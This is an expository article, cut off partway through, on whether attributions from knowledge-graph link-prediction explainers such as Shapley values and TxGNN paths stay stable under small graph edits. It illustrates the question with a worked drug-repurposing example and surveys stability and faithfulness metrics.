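# How Stable Explanations Are When a Knowledge Graph Is Slightly Edited

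## Knowledge graphs, the models that use them and the explanations they get

A knowledge graph is a set of facts, each linking two entities by a named relation. According to the survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), the term spread through research after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Such graphs now hold anything from general facts about people and places to the interactions of genes, drugs and diseases. Machine-learning models use them to predict missing facts, answer questions and recommend items. Explainers are methods that identify the facts behind a model's prediction. But the graphs change constantly, mostly by small amounts, so people who act on an explanation have reason to ask whether it would stay the same after the next few changes. The stability of an explanation is the degree to which it stays the same under a stated class of small edits to the graph.

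### Triples and missing facts

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (subject, relation, object). *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) gives (France, located in, Europe) and (Insulin, treats, Diabetes) as examples. In a drawing of the graph, the subjects and objects, called entities, are points, and each triple is an arrow labelled with its relation. Several arrows with different labels can connect the same two entities. These labels distinguish knowledge graphs from the graphs used in much of the research on explaining graph models, where all edges are of one kind.

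Real knowledge graphs are incomplete. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) notes that in 2015, 58% of the scientists in DBpedia, a graph that draws its facts from Wikipedia, had no link to their field of expertise. Link prediction is meant to fill in such missing links. Given an incomplete triple like (Insulin, treats, ?), a model scores the entities in the graph as candidates and ranks them.

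A small invented graph will serve as the running example. It has four triples:

- (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P)
- (Protein P, drives, Disease D)
- (Drug A, resembles, Drug B)
- (Drug B, treats, Disease D)

The model predicts a fifth triple, (Drug A, treats, Disease D). Two paths connect the drug to the disease: Drug A inhibits a protein that drives the disease, and it resembles a drug that already treats the disease. These four triples would be a small part of a much larger graph, with thousands of other drugs and diseases from which a model can learn that such patterns tend to go with treatment.

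### Three kinds of model

An embedding model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each entity and relation, and scores triples from these vectors. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed one of the simplest, TransE, which treats a relation as a movement through space. If a triple is true, then starting at the subject's vector and adding the relation's vector should land close to the object's vector. The score is the distance by which it misses, with a minus sign so that higher is better:

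$$f(s,r,o) = -\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{o}\rVert$$

For each true triple, the training procedure makes a corrupted copy by swapping the subject or the object for a random entity. It then adjusts the vectors until the true triple scores better than the corrupted one by a set margin. To test the result, Bordes and colleagues took triples the model had not trained on, removed the subject or the object, tried every entity in its place, and recorded the correct entity's rank. On an extract of the Freebase graph with 14,951 entities, the correct entity ranked in the top ten 47.1% of the time when they did not count other true answers as mistakes.

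In the running example, both routes can contribute to a single score. Training moves *Drug A + resembles* towards Drug B, and *Drug B + treats* towards Disease D. If the *resembles* vector is short, the two drugs are very close together, so *Drug A + treats* is also near Disease D. On the protein route, *Drug A + inhibits* is near Protein P, and adding *drives* gives a point near Disease D. If other drugs in the larger graph have moved the *treats* vector towards the sum of *inhibits* and *drives*, *Drug A + treats* is again near Disease D. After training, TransE computes the score from three vectors and no longer uses the graph.

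A graph neural network, by contrast, computes its output by passing information along the graph's edges. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, built one called TxGNN, which ranks existing drugs as possible treatments across 17,080 diseases. Every entity starts with a vector. In one round of message passing, the network multiplies each neighbour's vector by a matrix that belongs to the relation between them, averages the results within each relation, and adds those averages to the entity's own vector:

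$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \sum_r \frac{1}{|N_r(i)|}\sum_{j\in N_r(i)} W_r\,\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here $N_r(i)$ is the set of neighbours that relation $r$ connects to entity $i$, and $W_r$ is that relation's matrix. TxGNN's edges run both ways, so in the example Drug A and Disease D each receive messages from Protein P and Drug B in one round. To score the pair, the network multiplies their vectors entry by entry with a learned vector for *treats*, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. (TxGNN also uses information from similar diseases, a step omitted here.) Both vectors already contain information from Protein P and Drug B, which is how the two routes affect the score.

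Other systems search the graph when a user asks a question. Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one on biomedical questions in *PrimeKG-CL*. The system retrieves part of the graph and gives it to a language model as context. For the question "What might treat Disease D?", such a system could retrieve the four triples and put them in the prompt as text. Recommender systems can also use knowledge graphs. Bordes and colleagues describe recommender data as a graph whose entities are users and products and whose relations include buying and rating, so recommending a product amounts to ranking candidates for (this user, buys, ?). An embedding model or a graph neural network may do the ranking.

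### What an attribution looks like

An explainer returns an attribution, which is either a score for how much each triple contributed to a prediction or the set of triples that score highest. For the example graph, the first form is four numbers. TxGNN's explainer gives every edge a score between 0 and 1, and Huang and colleagues tested whether those scores identify the edges that matter to the model's predictions. When they kept only the edges above 0.5, about 15% of the graph, the model's accuracy went from 0.890 to 0.886 out of 1. When they kept only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence that the high-scoring edges carry most of the information needed for the predictions, but it doesn't show whether a different 15% would have done nearly as well.

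Lonardi and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of training triples, which should be short and should have a large effect on the prediction. In the example, the pair that runs through Drug B would be a candidate. The two aims can conflict. Suppose, in a case they describe, that removing one triple drops a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, while removing a certain pair drops it to rank 31. Neither explanation beats the other, since one is shorter and the other stronger. (Researchers also distinguish sets that a prediction needs from sets that would be enough for it on their own.)

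An attribution can also be a path, such as Drug A – inhibits – Protein P – drives – Disease D. The review *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* argues that a path from drug to target to disease is more useful than a score alone, because a reader can judge the biology of each step.

Healx, a British company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, has used paths in this way. *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery* (Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues, 2024) describes its work on Fragile X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder. Two existing drugs, Sulindac and Ibudilast, had ranked highly in several of the company's prediction models and had improved behaviour and cognition in mice. Those models did not use a knowledge graph, and their predictions came with no rationale. So the team ran AnyBURL, a program that learns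 logical rules from a knowledge graph, and kept only the paths that passed through genes or pathways with a known role in the disease. This left 249 paths for Sulindac and 324 for Ibudilast, few enough for experts to read. One rule in the paper, which closely resembles the Drug B route, is that a compound may treat a disease if it binds a gene that a second compound activates and the second compound is in trials for that disease.

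The team then compared the paths with gene activity in treated mice and found changes in several of the genes on them. This supports the paths less than it may seem to, because the published comparison lists only genes from the paths, not everything the drugs altered. The paths also explain why AnyBURL would choose these drugs, but other models had chosen them first. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution identifies what the model relied on. A path can be biologically sound without being faithful to the model that first suggested the drug.

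People rely on such explanations. In a pilot study by Huang and colleagues, twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists judged TxGNN's predictions 46% more accurately and with 49% more confidence when they could see the paths.

### Computing a triple's score

The simplest way to score a triple is to remove it and see what happens. If $f(G)$ is the model's score for the prediction with graph $G$, the removal score of a triple $e$ is

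$$\Delta(e) = f(G) - f(G\setminus\{e\})$$

This can miss triples that matter. If either route in the example is enough by itself to support the prediction, removing any one triple hardly changes the score, so all four look unimportant.

The Shapley value deals with this by trying each triple in the company of every possible selection of the others. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. Here the triples are the players and the model's score is the winnings:

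$$\phi(e) = \sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{e\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The number of triples is $n$, and $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the triples in $S$ are present. If triples are added to an empty graph one at a time, the Shapley value of $e$ is the average change in the score when $e$ is added, taken over all possible orders. The values of all the triples add up to the difference between the score with the full graph and the score with none of it, so when a prediction has two routes, the credit is shared between them rather than lost. The number of possible subsets grows from 16 for four triples to more than a billion for thirty, so in practice explainers limit the computation by sampling subsets or looking only at a small neighbourhood.

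### Editing the graph with or without retraining

Both formulas require the model's score on a graph with triples missing, and there are two ways to get this score. A frozen-model edit changes a trained model's input graph but not its parameters. A retraining edit changes the training graph and requires retraining the model or approximating the result.

The frozen version, which removes a triple without retraining the model, is easy to apply to a graph neural network. When (Drug B, treats, Disease D) is removed from the graph, the trained network can compute a new score without that triple's messages. The same is true of a system that retrieves triples to answer a question. Removing the triple doesn't change a trained TransE model's score, because that score depends only on vectors fixed during training. Measuring the triple's contribution therefore takes a second training run without it,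 and a Shapley value would take one run for every subset of triples. Lonardi and colleagues note that explainers typically avoid full retraining because of the computation it requires and use an approximation instead.

This is also why general-purpose explainers such as LIME, which score the parts of a model's input, do not carry over directly to embedding models. The input to TransE's score is three vectors, and Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent to Lucid*, point out that relevance scores for such vectors give a person very little insight into the prediction. Their method, KGEPrisma, needs no retraining. It finds training triples with similar vectors and searches the graph around them for shared patterns. In their example, which resembles the Drug A graph, a model predicts that SARS-CoV-2 enters cells through the ACE2 receptor. The explanation is that the virus has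 a spike protein and is related to SARS-CoV-1, which uses its own spike protein to bind ACE2.

TransE starts from random vectors and trains against randomly corrupted triples, so two training runs on the same graph give different models. This is called seed variation. Méroué and colleagues found that embedding models with similar overall accuracy could still disagree substantially about individual predictions. If an attribution changes after the graph is edited and the model retrained, some of the change may therefore be seed variation, so a fair comparison also needs models retrained on the old graph.

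### Why small edits are routine

An edit adds, deletes, relabels or rewires one or more triples, where rewiring means moving one end of a triple to a different entity. All four could easily happen to the Drug A graph. A curator might add a triple when a new experiment shows that Drug A inhibits a second protein, or delete the claim that Drug A resembles Drug B. A curator might also relabel a triple after deciding that Protein P is only "associated with" Disease D and does not drive it, or rewire one after noticing that the original source meant a different protein with a similar name.

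Large public graphs are edited constantly. Wikidata, the collaborative graph run by the Wikimedia Foundation, receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute from people and bots, according to *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026). Some edits record events in the world, some correct errors, and others come from vandalism or from disagreements between editors about how to represent a fact. Most edits are small. In *Wikidated 1.0* (2021), a dataset of Wikidata's revision history, 89% of revisions add fewer than ten triples and 80% delete none.

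Editors often don't record why they changed a knowledge graph. On Wikidata, they can mark a statement as deprecated instead of deleting it, but Cortés and colleagues found that only 35% of these markings had a stated reason. The most common reasons were housekeeping, such as an identifier that now redirects to another. When an explanation loses a triple, the user may be unable to tell quickly whether the fact was wrong or only its identifier was out of date.

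Biomedical graphs combine many databases that update on different schedules. Radwan and colleagues compared the June 2021 and July 2023 versions of PrimeKG, a graph of drugs, genes and diseases. The later version had 5.83 million new edges and had lost 889,000 old ones, about 11% of the original graph. These changes built up over two years through separate database releases. The Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, updates monthly, and the MONDO catalogue of diseases updates continuously. Other graphs come from software that extracts facts from research papers and makes mistakes. *A Literature-Based Knowledge Graph Embedding Method for Identifying Drug Repurposing Opportunities* uses such a graph, describes its data as noisy, and builds a measure of confidence in each fact into the model.

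Relations can change even when the entities stay the same, since new evidence may alter what biologists think connects a gene to a disease. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (2025) cites a long-running study showing that a decade of changes to the Gene Ontology led to different interpretations of biological experiments, depending on which release researchers used.

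## When an explanation ought to change after an edit

An explanation should change when the model's reliance on the facts changes, and otherwise stay the same. If a curator deletes a triple on which a prediction depended, an explanation that still cites it is out of date. Correcting an identifier that the model never used, however, should leave the explanation unchanged.

Nobody can observe reliance directly, so researchers infer it from how the model behaves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes the test that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. For a knowledge graph, the related inputs are versions of the graph with a few triples changed. Someone told that Drug A's predicted use rests mostly on Protein P should be better at guessing what happens to the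 score when the protein's triples are removed.

### Why stability is not enough

An explainer that returned the same triples whatever the graph looked like would be perfectly stable and useless. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the point formally. They define sensitivity as the largest change in an attribution when the input moves within a small radius, and the explanation that minimises it is a constant. (If a model ignored its graph altogether, a constant attribution would be right, but only if it gave every triple a score of zero.)

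When a model's reasoning changes abruptly between similar inputs, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on a single feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, after which the tree may use entirely different features. A link predictor could behave like this if it used one rule for proteins with ten or more known drugs and another for the rest. Adding a triple that gives a protein its tenth known drug would switch the rule, and the explanation should change with it. *ExSum* acknowledges that people find such models harder to understand. That is a reason to want a different model, because a steadier explanation of the same model would only hide its erratic behavior.

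Instability counts against an explainer when the explanation changes more than the model does. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the sensitivity of the model and the sensitivity of the explanation as separate quantities, and either can be larger. Explanations based on gradients, which score each input by how steeply the output responds to it, are often more sensitive than the model, because a network's gradients can be noisy where its output hardly moves. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an attribution is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. They measure infidelity as the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution implies and the actual change.

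They also tried averaging the attributions of many slightly altered copies of an input. On images of handwritten digits, this made a gradient explanation both steadier and more faithful, cutting its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that the same kind of averaging can also make an explanation less faithful as it becomes more robust. The two results are compatible because a little averaging cancels noise from the explainer, but too much mixes in the model's behaviour on inputs that it treats differently. Averaging only a little is harder on a graph, since even the most similar graph differs by a whole triple, and a route may depend on that one triple.

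A better way to get stable explanations is to start with a stable model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that if a model's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two nearby inputs, its Shapley values change by at most $2\sqrt[p]{d}\,L$ times that distance, where $d$ is the number of input features and $p$ depends on how distance is measured. The result is for numerical inputs, but the central step of the proof also works for triples. It shows that an edit can change a Shapley value by at most twice the largest change it makes to the model's score on any subset of the facts. The score on the full graph is only one of those subset scores.

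### The Drug A graph in numbers

Suppose the model gives the protein route a strength of $a = 0.8$ and the Drug B route a strength of $b = 0.5$, and combines them so that either can support the prediction alone:

$$f = 1-(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.9$$

Removing the protein route lowers the score by 0.4, and removing the Drug B route lowers it by 0.1. These drops total 0.5, much less than 0.9, because each route partly makes up for the loss of the other. A route's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over the two possible orders. The protein route adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.6. The Drug B route adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3.

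Now a curator deletes (Protein P, drives, Disease D), which breaks the protein route. The score falls to 0.5, and the Drug B route's value rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although its triples are unchanged. This rise is correct because the route is as strong as before but no longer shares credit with another. The other protein triple, (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P), remains in the graph, but its value should fall to zero because it is no longer part of a complete route.

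Restatements are more awkward. Suppose that instead of deleting a triple, the curator adds (Protein P, is inhibited by, Drug A). This is the inverse of a triple already in the graph, so it adds no new information, but its effect depends on the model.

If the model counts the inverse triple as a separate route of strength 0.8, the score rises to $1 - 0.2\times 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.98$. The protein's combined Shapley value rises from 0.60 to 0.77, with about 0.39 for each version of its route, while the Drug B route's value drops from 0.30 to 0.21. However, removing the original *inhibits* triple now lowers the score by only 0.08, back to 0.9, where it used to lower it by 0.4. A reader comparing only these two drops might conclude that the protein had lost most of its importance.

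Both explainers describe this model correctly, since neither copy of the fact matters much on its own now and the protein mechanism as a whole does have more influence on the prediction. The fault lies with the model, which counts a restatement as new evidence, and partly with the graph, which stores one fact twice without marking the copies as equivalent. A curator deciding whether to delete a doubtful triple needs the removal score, while a biologist interested in the mechanism needs the combined credit. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such choices need a justification, which can come from the form of the explanation, the rules on what it must disclose or the purpose of disclosing it. Its case study is a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for telling people why they were refused credit.

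If the model treats the two triples as one fact, the score stays at 0.9, as it should. But removing either copy alone now changes nothing because the other remains, so the removal score of the original triple drops from 0.4 to zero. This error comes from the explainer testing the copies one at a time, and removing both together gives 0.4 again. Shapley values are less distorted, but they still change. If each copy is a separate player, each gets 0.33 and the Drug B route falls from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the model uses the evidence exactly as it did before the edit. Treating the copies as a single player restores the original values of 0.6 for the triple and 0.3 for the Drug B route.

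### Five kinds of edit

The table applies the standard to five kinds of edit, using the same scoring formula and Shapley values. Each row starts from the original four triples.

| Edit | Example | New score | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant fact | Drug B's manufacturer | 0.90 | The new triple gets zero and the rest keep their values |
| Add a supporting fact | One that completes a third route, of strength 0.5 | 0.95 | The new route gets 0.24; the protein route falls from 0.60 to 0.47 and the Drug B route from 0.30 to 0.24 |
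| Delete one of several redundant supports | A triple on the protein route | 0.50 | The Drug B route rises from 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Restate a known fact | The inverse of the *inhibits* triple | 0.90 | The fact keeps its total credit, however the copies divide it |
| Change the prediction | Delete a triple from each route | 0 | The old explanation lapses and the new prediction needs its own |

The first row needs a qualification because a fact can be irrelevant to the biology and still affect the model. TxGNN averages messages within each relation, so if Drug A resembles only Drug B, Drug B's message counts in full. If an edit adds a triple stating that Drug A also resembles Drug C, which has nothing to do with Disease D, Drug B's message counts for half. The attribution of the route through Drug B should change accordingly. A biologist may object to the model's behavior, but the explanation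 should still show it.

In the second row, the old routes lose credit even though the prediction has become more secure. A reader who sees only the attributions could mistake this for a loss of support, so the score should appear next to the attributions.

When an edit changes the prediction, the explanations before and after it are of different predictions, so they need not be similar. If Disease E now ranks first for Drug A, its explanation need not resemble the one for Disease D. A strict limit on how fast explanations may change can do harm here because, as Subhash and colleagues point out, it makes an explanation insensitive to every small change in the input, including those that alter the prediction. They recommend making explanations as robust as possible while still requiring them to be faithful.

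### Edits that leave the prediction alone

Most researchers who test stability use a simpler rule than the table. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should not lead to substantially different explanations. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, apply this to graphs. If a tiny change to a node's features or edges doesn't affect the prediction, it should not drastically change the explanation. Their definitions are for graphs with one kind of edge, but the rule extends naturally to knowledge graphs, where a prediction-preserving edit should leave the attribution roughly as it was.

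This rule assumes that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that is true, an explainer that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stated this assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They found that much existing work relies on it, but they did not defend it. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) hypothesize more cautiously that if a small edit to a graph doesn't change the prediction, the model is very probably still working in essentially the same way. This hypothesis is most plausible for frozen-model edits.

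The rule also has a practical justification. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robustness matters to the extent that people want an explanation to reveal real patterns in the world. Data always contain some error, and if an explanation changes completely within that margin of error, it is weak evidence of anything outside the model. This may not matter to someone who is only debugging the model, but it presumably matters to the clinicians and pharmacists who read TxGNN's paths, since they want to know whether a drug could work. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. That may be true of explainers designed to track the model, but the constant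 explainer shows that robustness alone can't establish faithfulness.

The rule can fail because a model can give the same answer for new reasons. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a logic trap in which researchers blame the attribution method when attributions change and the prediction doesn't, though the model's reasoning may have changed. They note that when there are only two possible answers, a matching prediction is weak evidence of matching reasoning, since even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

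To show that this happens, they built a two-stage model whose reasons they could observe without trusting any explainer. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second judges whether the review is positive or negative from those words alone. They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each review with near-synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the prediction but changed the selected words as much as possible. For 31.8% of the reviews, they found a version in which the selection shared no words with the original selection, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. With 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

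The experiment shows that an unchanged prediction can rest on entirely different evidence. It doesn't show how often ordinary edits have this effect, because the team searched for the worst case and a fifth of a short review is only a few words. Luck is also more likely to preserve a prediction in a two-way choice than in link prediction, where it is unlikely to keep Disease D ranked first among thousands of diseases after an edit.

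A prediction can survive an edit that removes its main reason. In the Drug A graph, deleting the protein route leaves Disease D with a score of 0.5, which may still be the highest of any disease. The explanation may need to change even if the score stays the same. Suppose a curator relabels *drives* as *associated with*, which weakens the protein route to 0.5, and relabels *resembles* as *nearly identical to*, which strengthens the Drug B route to 0.8. The score is still exactly 0.9, but the protein route's Shapley value has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 and the Drug B route's has risen from 0.3 to 0.6. Shapley values depend on the model's score for every subset of the facts, and an edit that preserves the prediction constrains only the score for the full set.

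So the rule works as a presumption. A large change in the explanation after a small edit that leaves the prediction unchanged is a good reason to investigate, and it counts against the explainer once someone has checked that the model still relies on the facts in the same way. Ju and colleagues suggest making the presumption safer by testing explainers on models that resist adversarial changes and by leaving out low-confidence predictions.

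### Comparing the explanation with the model's own changes

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, try to build that check into the measurement. They argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies, and illustrate this with a small neural network that sorts points into two classes. They moved some points slightly without changing their predicted class, but the network's internal vectors for some of them ended up far from those of the originals and close to those of the opposite class.

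Their measures, called relative stability, divide the change in the explanation by a change in something else. Relative input stability divides by the change in the input, relative representation stability by the change in the network's internal vectors, and relative output stability by the change in the raw scores behind the prediction. Written for a graph $G$ and an edited graph $G'$, the version that uses internal vectors is

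$$\text{RRS} = \max_{G'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\mathbf{e}_G-\mathbf{e}_{G'}}{\mathbf{e}_G}\right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{\mathbf{h}_G-\mathbf{h}_{G'}}{\mathbf{h}_G}\right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

$\mathbf{e}$ is the attribution, $\mathbf{h}$ is the network's internal vector, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. A high value means the explanation changed a lot while the internal vector changed little.

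Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, including a random control, on tabular data on credit, bail and income. They used 100 test cases per dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%.

The relabelled Drug A graph shows why the choice of denominator matters. The output is the same before and after the edit, so relative output stability divides a large change in the explanation by $\epsilon$ and indicates extreme instability, even though the explanation should have changed. Relative representation stability does better if the network's internal vectors change with the labels. In a network like TxGNN they normally would, because each relation has its own matrix. But internal vectors can also change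 in ways that don't affect the prediction, and the measure would then understate the instability of an explanation that changed for no good reason.

Two more problems arise on knowledge graphs. The formula divides each triple's change by its original score, which is impossible for the many triples whose score is zero. And a constant explainer still gets a perfect result, because the top of the fraction is zero. Relative stability penalises explanations that move too much and never those that fail to move. The test of whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour catches the second failure, so an evaluation needs both. (Researchers are still looking for alternatives to such ratios. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), for instance, analyses stability through distributions.)

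### Changes that cannot affect the model

Sometimes the structure of a model guarantees that a change to its input makes no difference. A graph neural network gives the same output whatever order its input lists the nodes in. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, use such symmetries to test explainers. If $g$ is a change of this kind, such as renumbering the nodes, there are two correct responses:

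$$e(gx)=e(x)\ \text{(invariance)} \qquad\qquad e(gx)=g\,e(x)\ \text{(equivariance)}$$

An explanation that lists influential training examples should be invariant, so the list should stay the same after the renumbering. If the explanation instead scores parts of the input, it should be equivariant, which means each score moves with its part. For example, if the protein was node 7 and is now node 12, its score should move from position 7 to position 12. The test averages the similarity between the actual and correct explanations over many symmetries, and a perfect explainer scores 1. Since the model treats the original and transformed inputs identically, any lower score is due to the explainer.

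Crabbé and van der Schaar applied this to seven datasets, including 433 molecular graphs with 50 random renumberings each. Several popular explainers failed, including Gradient Shap, which compares each input with a randomly chosen baseline that doesn't respect the symmetry. Methods that find influential training examples from the model's loss (its training error) passed consistently. Any explanation that ought to be invariant can be made so by computing it for every symmetric version of the input and averaging the results.

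The same approach can be applied to restated facts in a knowledge graph. If a model treats (Drug A, inhibits, Protein P) and its inverse as one fact, replacing either with the other is a symmetry, and the fact should get the same score in both forms. Most other edits in the table have no such guarantee.

The guarantee is also easy to lose. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that explanations were much less consistent for image models that were only approximately invariant. In one case, the model's predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the equivariance of its gradients collapsed. They warn against assuming that an explainer that works well on an exactly invariant model will also work well on a nearly invariant one. Embedding models that have to be retrained are at best nearly invariant. Renumbering the entities before training TransE adds no information, but it can change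 each entity's random starting vector, so the attributions may differ through seed variation alone.

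## Measuring how far an explanation moves

To show that an explanation changed too much, a researcher must first measure how much it changed. This takes seven steps: choose a class and size of edit, apply the edit, check the prediction, run the explainer again, match up the two explanations, compute a distance between them, and combine the results of many edits. The choices made in these steps can change whether an explainer is judged stable. Most published procedures are for graphs with one kind of edge, so they need some adapting for knowledge graphs.

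### Choosing and counting the edits

Most researchers make edits at random. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of explainers for graph neural networks, adds edges between a set number of randomly chosen node pairs. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, instead set one probability for adding edges and another for removing them.

On a sparse graph, those two probabilities need to be very different. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 275 unconnected pairs. If every pair has a 1% chance of changing, the graph gains 2.75 edges and loses 0.25 on average. A knowledge graph with 10,000 entities and 20 relations has two billion possible triples, so a 1% chance of change would add about 20 million. It makes more sense to fix the number of triples to add, delete, relabel or rewire.

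The simplest measure of an edit's size is the number of triples that appear in only one of the two graphs:

$$d(G,G') = |G\setminus G'| + |G'\setminus G|$$

Adding or deleting a triple has size 1. Relabelling or rewiring a triple has size 2, because it removes one triple and adds another.

This count gives some very different edits the same size. Relabelling *drives* as *associated with* counts the same as relabelling it as *prevents*, which reverses the meaning. The count also leaves out how well connected an entity is. In TxGNN's averaging, a new neighbour makes up half of the average if the entity already had one neighbour of that kind, but only a thousandth if it had 999. However, an edge to an entity with so many neighbours also brings the entity at the other end within two steps of all of them, so the edit could matter less or more than its size suggests.

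Counting triples also gives a nonsensical edit, such as adding (Disease D, treats, Drug B), the same size as a plausible discovery. The model's training data contains no examples of a disease treating a drug, so its response to such an edit is poor evidence of how it behaves under real updates. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking edits from the graph's revision history, or by measuring the semantic similarity of the two graphs instead of counting triples.

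In *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) generate many altered graphs by random walks over the original and keep those closest to it under a similarity function. They tried two such functions with different scales, so stability values from one can't be compared with values from the other. They also use the same function to compare the explanations, so any difference it doesn't detect in the graphs will probably go undetected in the explanations too.

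### Checking the prediction

Even small random edits can change many predictions. *D4Explainer* (2023) includes tests on NCI1, a set of molecules that a model classifies by their activity against cancer cells. With more than 5% noise in the edges, only 65% of the altered molecules kept their original predicted label. Without a check that the prediction stayed the same, about a third of the comparisons would be between explanations of different predictions.

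Proszewska and Siddharth count only the altered graphs that keep their class. This is reasonable, but it selects the cases where the model is least sensitive. Researchers should therefore report the share of edits that left the class unchanged along with the stability score.

Keeping the same label is a weak condition. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, also require the model's raw scores or internal vectors to change by less than a small bound. For link prediction, this could mean that Disease D must still rank first for Drug A and its score must change by less than 0.1. Deleting the protein route might pass the first test but would fail the second, because the score falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The relabelling that swaps the strengths of the two routes passes both tests, and only a bound on the internal vectors might detect it.

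### Explaining again and matching the results

Many explainers give different answers on different runs. *GNNX-BENCH* tests GNNExplainer, which learns a weight for each edge, with three random seeds on the same model and unaltered graphs. On IMDB-B, a dataset of actor networks, two runs agreed on only about three of the ten edges in an explanation. So if an explanation still has only three of its ten edges after an edit, the edit may have had no effect. Any measurement with an explainer that uses randomness therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs on the unedited graph. If the edit involves retraining the model, it also needs a baseline for variation between training seeds.

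The next step is to match the parts of the two explanations. Verma and colleagues do this by comparing nodes' learned vectors. They pair the two most similar nodes, then the next most similar, and so on, and average the similarity of the pairs. If one explanation is larger, the average leaves out its unpaired nodes.

Matching is usually easier on a knowledge graph because the entities have identifiers. If an identifier now redirects to another, both graphs should use the new one, or the explanation will seem to have changed when it hasn't.

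To compare two explanations, we have to decide whether a relabelled triple still matches the original. Suppose an explanation consists of the two protein triples, and a curator relabels *drives* as *associated with*. If only identical triples match, the old and new explanations share one of the three triples that appear in either. If triples match whenever they connect the same entities, the explanations count as identical. Proszewska and Siddharth compare only the nodes in two explanations, which is even more lenient. On a knowledge graph, their measure would not detect a switch from *Drug A inhibits Protein P* to *Drug A activates Protein P*.

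When a triple exists in only one of the graphs, the measured change depends on whether the comparison includes it. With route strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, the Shapley value is 0.30 for each protein triple and 0.15 for each Drug B triple, because the two triples on a route share its credit equally. If a curator deletes (Protein P, drives, Disease D), the value of the *inhibits* triple falls to zero and the value of each Drug B triple rises to 0.25. The absolute changes add up to 0.8 if the deleted triple is given a score of zero in the new graph, or 0.5 if it is left out of both lists.

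No correct explainer could avoid the difference of 0.3, because the triple is gone. The smaller total is therefore a fairer measure of the explainer, while the larger one better shows a user how much of the old explanation no longer holds. When a triple is added, leaving it out of the total can hide a mistake, since an explainer might wrongly give a high score to an irrelevant fact. Reporting both totals is safest.

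### Four ways to compare two explanations

Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the $k$ highest-scoring triples before and after an edit. Top-k overlap is the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared triples by the number that appear in either set, so it also works when the sets differ in size:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

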